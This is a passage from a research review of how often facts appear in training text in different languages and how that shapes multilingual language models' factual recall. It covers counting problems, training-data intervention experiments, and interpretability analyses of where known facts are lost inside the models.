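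Frequency still matters for the few facts that are common. In the seven languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, the model correctly answered 51 of the 71 facts that reach the threshold (72%), but only 21% of the rarer ones. The choice of thresholds exaggerates this contrast, but probably doesn't create it. The rule predicts poorly mainly because so few facts in these languages are frequent enough for it to apply. A high count in Greek is a reasonably good sign that OLMo-7B will answer correctly, but a low count adds little to knowing that the question is in Greek.

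### Rare facts that the model gets right

Liu and colleagues credit most of the correct answers below the threshold to transfer from English, but some may not need transfer. "Rare" here means anything below the threshold, which in Turkish includes facts with up to 3,067 documents. Merullo and colleagues found that around 1,000 joint appearances were enough for OLMo-7B to form a simple, stable representation, so the model could have learned some of these facts from the documents counted for Turkish.

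Guessing is a bigger concern. The surprising successes are concentrated in relations with few possible answers, especially continent and religion, which make up 337 of the 1,197 facts. A model that picked one of six continents at random would get about 35 of the 212 continent questions right, equal to a sixth of all the tested model's correct answers in Arabic. It could do better by always naming the most common continent, or by judging from the sound of a country's name. In Arabic, accuracy was close to zero for places of birth, where blind guessing rarely succeeds. Merullo and colleagues dropped a relation about the continents of landmarks from their study because the answer was Antarctica in 74% of cases.

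Correct guesses are common in such tests. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 English items that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL, an older model, had answered all of them correctly, but the team judged that 510 of its answers probably relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden.

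Liu and colleagues offer more direct evidence for transfer. They compared the model's internal vector for each question with its vector for the English version, and the two were more alike for rare facts that the model got right than for rare facts that it got wrong. Transfer would produce this difference, but the comparison mixes relations. If continent questions are both easy to guess and similar to their English versions, the difference would appear without any transfer of facts. The timing also weakens the case for transfer, because a clear difference emerged only after about 50,000 training steps, whereas in Arabic, Greek and Korean the model got over 60% of these facts right within the first 20,000. Comparing right and wrong answers within one relation would be a better test, as would asking about invented countries to see how often the model names a continent anyway.

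*Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) raises similar doubts about multilingual BERT. It examines facts that the model answered correctly in a language even though that language's Wikipedia, which the model was trained on, did not contain them. Only a fraction of these facts still looked like cases of transfer on closer inspection. The CLKT_X results show that transfer happens, but it is still unclear how many of OLMo-7B's rare successes depend on it.

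### Why the counts are unreliable

Random counting errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so frequency may matter more than these studies suggest. But some errors are larger in certain languages, which can distort comparisons between languages.

Some names are ambiguous, such as "Buffalo", which can be a city, an animal or an American football team. Gottesman and colleagues compared ways of finding passages about 1,000 entities in English Wikipedia. With an index built mainly from links and an entity linker, at least 97% of the passages they checked were about the right entity, however many they retrieved. The share fell to 84% when they searched for the exact full name, and to 27% when they ignored capital letters and added alternative names such as "City of Light". Adding names finds more true mentions, but here it added even more false ones.

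**Alternative names.** A model may answer a question correctly when it uses one name for the subject and incorrectly when it uses another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked English questions twice, changing only the name of the subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" did not make the answer worse. In general, small spelling changes affected answers less than abbreviations and pseudonyms did.

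It is therefore unclear whether to count mentions of an entity or of a particular name. Nishida and colleagues counted both for ten models and scored individual questions instead of groups. The entity's total frequency correlated with accuracy at only 0.06 to 0.15 after controlling for the name's frequency, and the name's frequency correlated at 0.04 to 0.10 after controlling for the total. Each count adds only a little information beyond the other.

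Many languages inflect names, so a name's form depends on its role in the sentence. The Russian for "Paris is the capital of France" is Париж — столица Франции, but the dictionary form of France is Франция, so an exact search for Франция misses this sentence. Liu and colleagues used a tool that searches for exact strings, which probably undercounts Russian, Ukrainian and Greek facts more than English or Chinese ones.

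To check whether identical spellings had distorted their results, Liu and colleagues removed facts whose subject and object are both spelled the same in another of the 12 languages. This removed 264 of the Spanish facts and none of the Arabic ones, and the general pattern held. But the check covers only those 12 languages, which don't include Italian. "Italia" and "Roma" are spelled the same in Spanish and Italian, so Italian documents still add to the Spanish count.

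A model trains on its corpus in pieces of fixed length, so two names in one long document may end up in different pieces. Merullo and colleagues compared document counts with counts over the pieces that OLMo-7B trained on. Document counts were slightly too high, but the two had a correlation of 0.99, so this is a minor problem for factual relations. Commonsense relations are harder to count either way, because a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

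Companies rarely publish their training corpora, so many researchers use an entity's Wikipedia page views as a substitute for its frequency. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) compared page views with actual entity counts in a 7.4-trillion-token corpus used to train newer OLMo models. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the entities, averaged 0.76 across five entity types.

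That figure overstates how useful page views are. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common of 5,000 entities and left out the rest. A measure that separated these two groups but ordered the entities within each group at random would already reach 0.75. The correlation averaged 0.41 among the 200 most common entities and 0.10 among the 200 rarest. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) also found only a weak correlation, 0.34, between page views and mentions in a sample of English Wikipedia articles.

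Counts from another public corpus are a better substitute, at least in English. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between fact frequencies in five English corpora.

The amount of text in a language is an even cruder measure of how often entities appear in it. Zhao and colleagues found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.51 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and multilingual BERT's accuracy in that language. The model scored 17% in Italian and 1% in Japanese, although both have large Wikipedias. On single-token answers it scored 15% in both languages, but Japanese had only 126 such answers and Italian had 1,675. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how the model splits names into tokens.

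Better search tools would reduce some of these errors, but finding every appearance of a fact in a very large corpus is often impractical. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by adding invented facts to the training text, so the researchers know exactly how often the model is trained on each fact and in which language.

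## Does changing the training text change the answers?

The main weakness of studies that compare frequency with accuracy, including the test of OLMo-7B by Liu and colleagues, is that they cannot isolate why a model answers correctly. Famous entities are frequent in every language, so a model that answers a question about Einstein correctly in Persian may have learned the answer from Persian text, English text, or both. Questions about famous entities may also be easier to guess. Better counts or a larger sample would not separate these explanations.

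An experimenter can separate them by changing how often a fact appears in one language and leaving the other language alone. Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents to do this, but only within English. Two experiments from September 2026 involve two languages. One removes facts from the training text, and the other adds them.

### Taking facts out of Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and some computer code. They trained it further on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixing in some of the original data so that the model would keep its English knowledge. Persian makes transfer difficult because it has a different script and shares almost no tokens with English.

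The facts came from SIFT, a set of 500 fact triples that the team built. They cover 20 relations, such as place of birth, capital and manufacturer. The subject is known worldwide in 386 triples and comes from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world in the other 114. A native speaker checked the facts, and the team had the test sentences written directly in Persian rather than translated. The team left out a few subjects, including Iran, China and Samsung, because deleting every sentence about them would have distorted the Persian text. The results therefore don't cover the most common names.

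The team prepared several versions of the Persian text and trained a separate copy of the English model on each. For the main version, they deleted every sentence that named a subject, in any spelling. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text that mentioned none of the subjects or answers.

To test a fact, the researchers put five candidate answers into the same Persian sentence and took the one with the highest model probability, averaged over five wordings, as the model's answer. The four wrong candidates, or distractors, came in two kinds. Hard distractors are close to the right answer in meaning or culture. For a capital, they include the largest other city in the country and the capitals of its neighbours, and for an Iranian's birthplace, they are other Iranian cities. Random distractors are answers to other questions about the same relation, so an Iranian poet's birthplace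 might appear beside Vienna and Chicago.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Right answers, hard distractors | Right answers, random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| Without unrelated sentences (the control) | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |
| Without sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
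| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| No Persian training at all | – | 26.0% | 31.4% |

On hard distractors, removing the subjects lowered right answers from 233 to 162 out of 500. Removing unrelated text had no such effect, so the loss came from the missing sentences rather than the smaller amount of Persian. The model's English accuracy stayed between 51.6% and 54.2% in all versions with Persian training.

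Without Persian training, the English model scored 26%, somewhat above the 20% expected from blind guessing. Training on the full Persian text raised the score by 20.6 points, but removing the sentences about the subjects eliminated 14.2 points of that gain. Accuracy fell even on well-known facts. On questions about which country a city is the capital of, it dropped from 96% to 48% in Persian, although the original English model got at least 92% of these facts right in English.

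In another version of the text, deleting the sentences that name both the subject and the answer lowered the score by 6.6 points, though they made up only 0.6% of the text. A further version also deleted the remaining sentences about the subject, which lowered the score by another 7.6 points. A biography may name a person in one sentence and the birthplace in the next, so counting only sentences that contain both names would miss much of the useful text. Counting fact frequency over whole documents would include it.

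In the version with neutral sentences, the team replaced each sentence about a subject with one that was true of any person, city or company and revealed nothing about the fact. The subject's name remained, but accuracy fell almost to the floor. So high entity frequency helps a model little if the mentions contain no facts. It is less clear whether seeing the name helps at all, because the neutral version did worse than deletion when the test sentences were statements (28.0% against 32.4%) but better when they were questions (31.1% against 28.2%).

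### How much came over from English?

When the Persian text never mentions a subject, a right answer in Persian must come from English or from guessing. The model trained on this text got 258 of the 500 facts right in English. It also got 103 of those right in Persian, a transfer score of 39.9%, compared with 24.4% of the 242 facts it didn't get right in English.

Much of the 39.9% is guessing. The original English model, which had no Persian training, already scored 27.5% on the facts it knew in English. If we take that as the rate of lucky guesses, about 17% of the English answers really crossed into Persian, or one in six:

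(39.9 − 27.5) / (100 − 27.5) = 0.17

Even this could be too high. The original model can hardly read Persian, and a model that reads it well may guess better from the sound of a name or the type of question, without knowing the fact. Training a Persian-only model on the text without the subjects would show how much such guessing raises the score. Oji and colleagues trained a Persian-only model, but only on the full text. It scored 35.0% in Persian, while the model that started from English scored 46.6%. Starting from English therefore helped, through either transferred facts or better general ability.

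Transfer also rose with the subject's frequency in English. It was near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. For subjects with 1 million to 10 million English mentions, the model trained on the full Persian text scored 82%, so even frequent English mentions did not fully make up for missing Persian ones.

The researchers manipulated only the Persian mentions. They started from an already trained English model, so they could observe English frequency but not change it. Fame could therefore still explain this trend. Countries and capital cities, for instance, are presumably among the most frequent subjects, and questions about them are among the easiest. Lucky guesses are another problem, because a correct English answer about a rare subject is more likely to be a guess, in which case the model has no knowledge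 to transfer to Persian.

The subjects of general and Persian-related facts appear about equally often in the Persian text, with medians of 35,000 and 40,000 mentions per subject. In the English text, the median is 196,000 for general facts and 284 for Persian-related ones. Transfer scores were 41.5% for general facts and 25.0% for Persian-related ones, which looks like a clear effect of English frequency.

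But the 25.0% comes from 6 right answers out of 24. The model answered only 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts correctly in English, or 21.1%, and guessing would have produced about 23 correct answers. It had apparently learned almost none of these facts in English, so its score doesn't show whether rare facts are harder to transfer. The comparison does support the claim that the model failed to learn rare facts in the first place.

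With random distractors the order reversed, and accuracy was 55.2% on Persian-related facts and 48.7% on general ones. A Persian name is a strong hint when only one of the five options is Iranian. The original English model got 44.2% on the Persian-related facts in this format, even though it had no Persian training. A researcher who used only random distractors would have concluded that the rarer facts transferred better.

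### Putting invented facts into two languages

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) controlled how often each fact appeared in both languages. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and had a language model write a few hundred short texts about each one in every language. The texts imitate blog posts, advertisements and forum replies to vary how each fact is worded.

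They divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. The facts in each group appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, with a different combination for each group. They mixed texts containing these facts into ordinary training text, half in each language, and trained two models from scratch, one with 360 million parameters on 7.2 billion tokens and the other with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. They then asked each model five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language.

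Within a single language, more exposures raised the small model's accuracy from about 34% with none to 96% with many. Accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Fame can't explain the increase, because nobody outside the experiment had ever written about these entities.

For exposures in the other language, the team fitted a straight-line model to the results:

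accuracy in A = α + β_A · N_A + β_B · N_B + error

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, and α is the accuracy without any. β_A is the gain from one exposure in A, the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one in B. A thousand exposures in B add 1,000 · β_B to accuracy. To find how many exposures in A would add as much, set the two gains equal:

x · β_A = 1,000 · β_B, so x = 1,000 · β_B / β_A

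The ratio β_B / β_A is the number of native exposures that have the same effect as one foreign exposure. The equivalence score is this ratio as a percentage, averaged over both directions. A score of 100% would mean that the language of a text makes no difference, and 0% would mean that foreign text doesn't help at all. At 5.9%, 1,000 foreign exposures have the same effect as about 59 native ones. Guessing affects this score less than it affects a transfer score, because α accounts for the right answers that a model gets without any exposure.

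| Languages | Parameters | Equivalence score |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |

The negative scores are random variation around zero. In the small English–Arabic model, 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy on the English questions by about 49 percentage points, while 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3 points.

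### How solid is the figure of 59?

The figure depends heavily on the straight line, which fits poorly because accuracy levels off. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curve:

accuracy in A = a · log(N_A + s · N_B + 1) + b

Here s is how much a foreign exposure counts relative to an English one. The curve explains 92% of the variation in the 7-billion-parameter model's results, compared with 58% for the line, but it gives an s of 0.09%. A thousand Arabic exposures would then count as much as about one English exposure, compared with 59 under the line. The researchers prefer the line because a, b and s can compensate for one another in the curve, which makes s hard to estimate.

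The line and the curve disagree less than they seem to. For a fact with no native exposures, the line implies that 1,000 foreign exposures would bring 5.9% of the accuracy gain from 1,000 native ones. The curve implies log(1.9) / log(1,001), or about 9%, because the first native exposure raises accuracy much more than the thousandth. Under both, the foreign exposures bring less than a tenth of the native gain, which is a safer way to describe the result than stating how many foreign exposures equal one native exposure.

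The improvement with model size is much less certain. Increasing the model from 360 million to 7 billion parameters raises transfer between English and Arabic from 0.9% to 5.9% on the straight-line score, but lowers it from 0.15% to 0.09% on the curve. The team trained each configuration only once, and the 95% interval for the small model alone runs from −5.5% to 7.4%.

### Two copies of English

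Arabic and English differ in grammar, script and subject matter, and any of these differences might block transfer. To rule them out, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They doubled the vocabulary so that every token had two numbers, one for each copy. If "dog" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 66,036 in the second. Each training document used only one set of numbers. The copies have the same grammar, and words are split in the same places, but the model is never told that the two tokens mean the same thing.

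Transfer failed completely. It also failed (−0.1%) when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts, which made every ordinary entity equally frequent in both. The models learned very similar relations among the tokens in each copy, but they didn't link each token to its counterpart in the other copy. Separate tokens are enough to cause language-dependent errors, even between otherwise identical languages. Frequency in the language of the question then matters a great deal, because the model has to learn each fact separately in each copy.

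The team next let corresponding tokens share part of their vectors. Each token's vector in the small model has 960 numbers. The score rose to only 8.6% when the tokens shared 20% of these numbers, but reached 82.7% when they shared 50% and 95.8% when they shared 90%. When the two tokens began training with identical vectors that could then change freely, the score was 78.6%.

### Translating word by word

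If separate tokens are the obstacle, writing Arabic with English tokens should improve transfer. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word in the training text with an English one from a dictionary and kept the Arabic word order. An Arabic sentence meaning "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". Where several Arabic words share an English translation, the researchers added a number to it, as in "dog1", so that a program can recover the original Arabic.

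This raised the equivalence score from 0.9% to 12.6% in the small English–Arabic model and from 5.9% to 12.5% in the large one. For English and Russian, the score rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. The reported 14-fold improvement in the small English–Arabic model means little because the starting value could be zero. The difference of 11.7 points is more reliable, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 16.1. The Arabic text was machine-translated from English and might have resembled it too closely, but that can't explain the Russian gain because Russian speakers wrote the Russian text.

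The English words have to mean the same as the Arabic words they replace. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English word, the score for Arabic was only 3.0%. The score was −0.3% when they spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters.

Word-by-word translation still leaves most of the gap in place, and several changes that worked well between the two copies of English did very little for Arabic:

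| Change to the small model's training | Two copies of English | English and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.6% | 0.9% |
| The same 8% of tokens in common | 51.7% | 1.6% |
| Words swapped between languages in 60% of documents | 71.8% | 2.2% |
| Half of each vector in common* | 82.7% | 1.7% |
| 90% of each vector in common* | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| All tokens in common* | 100% (by definition) | 12.6% |

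*For Arabic, after word-by-word translation.

Separate tokens can't be the only obstacle between English and Arabic, or the last row would show close to 100% for both. The dictionary is imperfect, and the languages still differ in grammar and in the range of meanings each word has. Gaber and colleagues write that separate tokens "gate" transfer, which is fair if they mean that removing separate tokens is necessary in this set-up. But removing them is far from sufficient.

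### Do the two experiments agree?

The finding that 39.9% of English answers carry over into Persian is compatible with an equivalence score of 0.9% or 5.9%, because the percentages measure different things. A transfer score is the share of facts that carry over, regardless of how many times the model has seen each one, and it includes lucky guesses. The equivalence score measures the value of one more exposure to a fact.

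Even a small effect per exposure could add up to visible transfer for famous entities but not for obscure ones. If each English mention counted 0.9% as much as a native one, the 196,000 English mentions of a typical general subject in SIFT would count as much as about 1,800 native mentions, and the 284 mentions of a typical Persian-related subject would count as much as fewer than three. This is only an illustration, because most mentions of an entity don't state the fact in question and the 0.9% is indistinguishable from zero.

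The ranges of the two experiments are also compatible. Oji and colleagues found transfer near its lowest level for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and Gaber and colleagues tried at most 1,000 exposures. Neither team has shown the effect of raising a fact's English frequency from 1,000 to 100,000. We would need that experiment to know whether the upward trend in transfer to Persian comes from English frequency or from fame.

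Both experiments also make it unusually hard to match names across languages. After the deletions, the Persian text never contains the Persian spelling of a subject's name, so the model has to recognize the name in the test without having seen that spelling before. Invented names cause the same problem in Arabic. Ordinary text offers more help, for example when a Persian article also gives a foreign name in Latin letters. But unfamiliar names aren't the whole explanation, because the English–Arabic score was still only 1.3% when the invented facts were about people with common first and last names.

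### Have others found the same?

The closest thing to a replication of the cloned-English result is an earlier paper, *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026). It trained models of up to about a billion parameters on two to eight copies of English and measured how well they predicted text, not whether they recalled facts. With more copies, the models learned more slowly and predicted text less well at the end of training. One 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps with eight copies as with one to reach the same level. The same happened to a lesser degree with real languages. Small models trained on English and Chinese did only slightly better with a shared set of tokens than with two separate sets.

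Their results differ from those of Gaber and colleagues on one point. Giving corresponding tokens identical starting vectors fully removed the disadvantage of having two copies, but in the later experiment it restored only 78.6% of the value of an exposure, possibly because predicting ordinary text is easier than recalling a rare fact.

The equal split between languages may also have lowered transfer. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained models on two copies of English in different proportions. With equal shares, a model did worse on each copy than a model trained on that copy alone. With shares of 90% and 10%, it did as well on the smaller copy as a model trained on twice as much text in that copy. The unequal split is closer to how developers train many real models, including LLaMA2. But the advantage of unequal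 shares was much smaller with English and French, and it disappeared with longer training. Nobody yet knows whether an unequal mix would have raised the scores for Arabic and Russian.

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, found far more transfer in a different setup. They trained tiny models (about two million parameters) on thousands of invented births and deaths in two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. People, cities and years were spelled the same in both languages, so the models didn't have to connect different spellings of a name. This probably explains part of the difference from the English–Arabic results.

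Blum and colleagues' most relevant test changed how often each answer appeared in each language. They started with one set of facts and added new ones in two ways. In the balanced version, every city and year was then equally frequent in both languages. In the unbalanced version, they added the same new facts to whichever language already mentioned the answer more. Transfer between the languages was consistently worst in the unbalanced version. They explain that when the language of a sentence is a good clue to the answer, as when Spanish text mostly mentions Spanish cities, a model learns early to tell the languages apart and stores their facts separately. Transfer was also worse when the languages were easier to tell apart.

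If this holds for real languages, unequal frequency both gives the model fewer chances to learn a fact in the language where it is rare and makes the model less likely to transfer it from the other language.

Studies that give existing models additional training are consistent with these findings. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports limited transfer between English and Japanese when a model trains on biomedical text in only one of them. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025) observed that knowledge that appears more often transfers more easily between languages, though they too did not isolate the effect of frequency in the source language.

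### Do the results apply to the largest models?

Text that states a fact in the language of the question makes a correct answer in that language more likely. Removing such text lowered accuracy in a model with 572 million parameters, and adding it raised accuracy in models with 360 million and 7 billion. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar effect within English in a model with 4.8 billion parameters. The effect probably holds in larger models too, although a fact has to be rarer before they fail to learn it.

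The low transfer rates may not hold for larger models trained on more text. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what OLMo-7B had seen when Liu and colleagues measured its correlation of 0.93. Much larger models clearly do transfer facts. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 65.0% on ECLeKTic, where open-ended answers make lucky guesses rarer. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize passages from 20 books in ten languages. They made new translations into six languages with little text, including Sesotho and Tahitian, and found that models could recall the content even where the training data had no direct translation. Famous books are an easy case, since people quote and discuss them everywhere and a character's name can give a passage away. Still, a model that stored each language's knowledge separately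 could not recall a book in a language where it had never seen the book's content.

Guo and colleagues found that larger models transfer more but that the gains diminish with size. The experiments with invented facts can't show where the gains level off, because they compare only two sizes with one training run each. Repeating them at several larger sizes, with an unequal mix of languages and with text that gives each invented name in both spellings, would take a lot of computing, since the 7-billion-parameter runs took 12,000 to 15,000 hours of processor time each.

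## Where inside the model is a known fact lost?

LLaMA2 answers "Ottawa" in English and 多伦多 (Toronto) in Chinese, so it has learned the fact but loses it somewhere between the Chinese question and the answer. In an open model, researchers can look for where this happens by reading the numbers inside the model while it processes a question, or by changing some of them and checking whether the answer changes.

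A model processes text in a fixed series of steps called layers, of which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 has 32. Every token of the question has its own vector, and each layer updates all the vectors, partly by passing information from earlier tokens to later ones. The answer comes from the last token's vector after the last layer. If a question about Canada's capital ends in "The answer is:", the information about Canada and its capital has to reach the colon's vector.

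### From the name to the answer

Researchers usually describe three stages. The model first recognizes the name 加拿大 and connects it with what it has learned about Canada. It then looks up the capital in a representation that the languages largely share. In the last layers, it turns the result into Chinese.

Some of the evidence comes from causal tracing, which adds random noise to part of a model's input and then restores the model's intermediate values one at a time. The more a restored value helps recover the right answer, the stronger its effect. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used this method in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, adding noise to the subject's name in questions that three multilingual models had answered correctly. In two of the models, restoring the early processing of the name's last token had a strong effect, in much the same layers for every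 language. The third model, XGLM, didn't show this early effect. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) reports similar effects for facts about cities in four larger models, one in the middle layers at the subject's name and a later one where the model retrieves the answer.

Fierro and colleagues also used activation patching, in which they copied the last token's vector from an English question into the model's processing of a question in another language. The vector worked like an instruction, such as "find the capital", which the model applied to the subject of the other question. In XGLM and EuroLLM, vectors from earlier layers carried only the relation, and vectors from later layers also carried the language of the answer. Because English instructions worked on Spanish and Russian subjects, the models probably represent subjects in those languages much as they do in English.

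The relation seems to reach the last token well before the entity does. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) used patching to find the layers where each begins to determine the output, and the relation did so 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity. Information about the entity was available early, but only at the tokens of its name.

### Errors in the last layers

Wang and colleagues were the first to apply such methods to language-dependent errors. Their test set, KLAR, has 2,619 facts about 20 relations, each in 17 languages. They took the facts from Qi and colleagues' test, dropped relations with several correct answers, and reworded the questions so that the answer always comes last. They used GPT-3.5 to translate the questions, then checked the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by reading them and the others by translating them back. Almost a quarter of the facts concern official languages,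 which a model can often guess from a country's name.

They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and a small version of BLOOM, with 560 million parameters and 24 layers, in seven. They used the logit lens to follow an answer through the layers. This method treats a vector from a middle layer as if it came from the last one, and ranks the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there.

In LLaMA2, the correct answer began to rise in this ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the question's language. At layer 28, the English word fell back while the word in the question's language kept rising. In BLOOM, both words began to rise around layer 15 and diverged in the same way at layer 19.

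The team also measured how similar the last token's vector was for pairs of questions in different languages, and found the same order of events. In LLaMA2, the vectors for questions about different relations became dissimilar around layer 9. Vectors for questions about the same relation but different subjects, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, became dissimilar from layer 12. Vectors for the same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28. The model therefore seems to process the relation first, then the answer, and the language last.

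When the model answered correctly in English but not in another language, the correct answer usually rose in rank through the middle layers as normal, but a wrong answer in the question's language overtook it near the final layer. For example, when the model was asked in Chinese about the capital of West Germany, the correct answer in English ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers, but the model's final answer was wrong.

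Wang and colleagues illustrate this pattern with averages and examples, but they do not report how many errors fit it. They also chose questions that the model answers correctly in English, which leaves out facts it has never learned.

### Does skipping the last layers help?

If the last layers lose the answer, bypassing them should help. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple formula for each language that predicts the final vector from an earlier one:

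final vector ≈ W · earlier vector + b

They estimated W and b from 25 correctly answered questions per relation and replaced the last layers with the formula, starting from layer 30 in LLaMA2 and layer 21 in BLOOM. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

The improvement looks like support for the late-switch explanation, but English questions improved too:

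| Model | Language of the questions | Original accuracy | With the shortcut | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | English | 81.4% | 85.1% | 3.7 |
| LLaMA2 | Average of 11 others | 70.6% | 75.3% | 4.7 |
| BLOOM | English | 46.8% | 58.2% | 11.4 |
| BLOOM | Average of 6 others | 42.6% | 50.6% | 7.9 |

LLaMA2's middle layers already favour English words, so an English question needs no switch of language, and most of the gain must have another cause. Possible exceptions are Chinese and Japanese, which each gained about 7.5 points in LLaMA2, twice as much as English. In BLOOM, by far the largest gain was on continents, from 19% to 56%, and continents are easy to guess. The shortcut shows that the last layers sometimes turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but this happens in English too.

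### How many errors start earlier?

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, did count the errors. They put 477 facts to Llama-3.2-3B in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish and used the logit lens to see whether the correct English answer ever reached first place. Out of every 1,000 questions, the results were approximately:

- 213 correct answers;
- 171 errors where the English answer reached first place in the middle layers but the final answer was wrong;
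- 616 errors where the correct English answer never reached first place.

By this count, only 22% of the errors arose at the switch into the question's language. The figure doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, because Lu and colleagues didn't limit their count to facts that the model knows in English. Some of the 616 are probably facts it doesn't know at all. Their questions also came without worked examples. Adding five helped the model a great deal, so without them it must often have failed to work out what kind of answer the sentence called for. The word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at layer 16 for 43% of the English questions but only 33% of those in other languages.

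Lu and colleagues then tried to repair both kinds of error. For the late ones, they compared the model's average vector when it translates a word with its average vector when it recalls a fact. They added the difference at layer 21:

new vector = old vector + (average when translating − average when recalling)

Among questions where the correct English answer had appeared, the share with a correct final answer rose from 40% to 68%. The gains were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. To address the earlier errors, the researchers added the average vector from questions with five worked examples at layer 3. Together, the two changes raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

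Each added vector was the same for all languages and relations, so it couldn't supply the name of a particular capital or currency. The model must already have stored most of the recovered answers, and its earlier errors on those questions were retrieval failures in the sense used here. Some of the other recovered answers may have been lucky guesses, helped by a better indication of the expected type of answer.

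### Late errors without any facts

Translating single words tests the last stage almost on its own, because the model doesn't have to recall a fact. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, translate 400 common words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They counted an error as late if the final word was wrong but the right meaning had appeared in an intermediate layer, in any language except the source. Most errors were late for 65% of the 108 language pairs in Aya-23 and 78% in Llama-3.1. When Llama-3.1 translated from Spanish to Marathi, 91% of its errors were late.

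This method counts late errors generously, because the right word could appear in any of several layers and dozens of languages. The differences between languages are still informative. For most Spanish and Hindi words, the right meaning appeared in the middle layers even when the target was a language with little text, such as Nepali, but the model then failed to write it. When Aya-23 translated from Telugu, which its developers had not tuned it for, the right meaning appeared for only 25% of the words. Weakness in the target language mostly caused late errors, and weakness in the source language caused early ones. A factual question is asked and answered in the same language, so a model that is weak in Telugu could make either kind of error.

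At this stage, a model can retrieve the right fact but state it in the wrong language. *PolyFact* (2026) reports that, in languages with the Latin alphabet, models often give the right answer in English instead of the question's language. A test that looks for the local name marks these answers as errors.

### Is the shared representation English?

The logit lens suggests that LLaMA2 works in English and translates at the end, but the result depends partly on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examined the same internal vectors with three methods. The ordinary logit lens found the most English. The tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer, favoured the languages of the task, as did a statistical method that compares a vector with typical vectors for each language, regardless of which words it would produce.

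None of these methods is clearly the right one. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may detect the final language too early. A vector can also resemble typical Turkish vectors and still produce an English word through the logit lens. Results also vary by model. English was a stronger competitor in LLaMA2 than in Aya-23 or Apertus, whose training was more multilingual. Even with the logit lens, Bafna and colleagues found that only 31% of the correct intermediate words in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama-3.1 were English. Most of the rest were in other languages with plenty of text.

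*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) provides evidence from both patching and the logit lens that the model switches to the target language late. When the model had to switch from English to Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10% of the probability through layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. The middle layers tended towards English and the Latin alphabet, whatever the target language.

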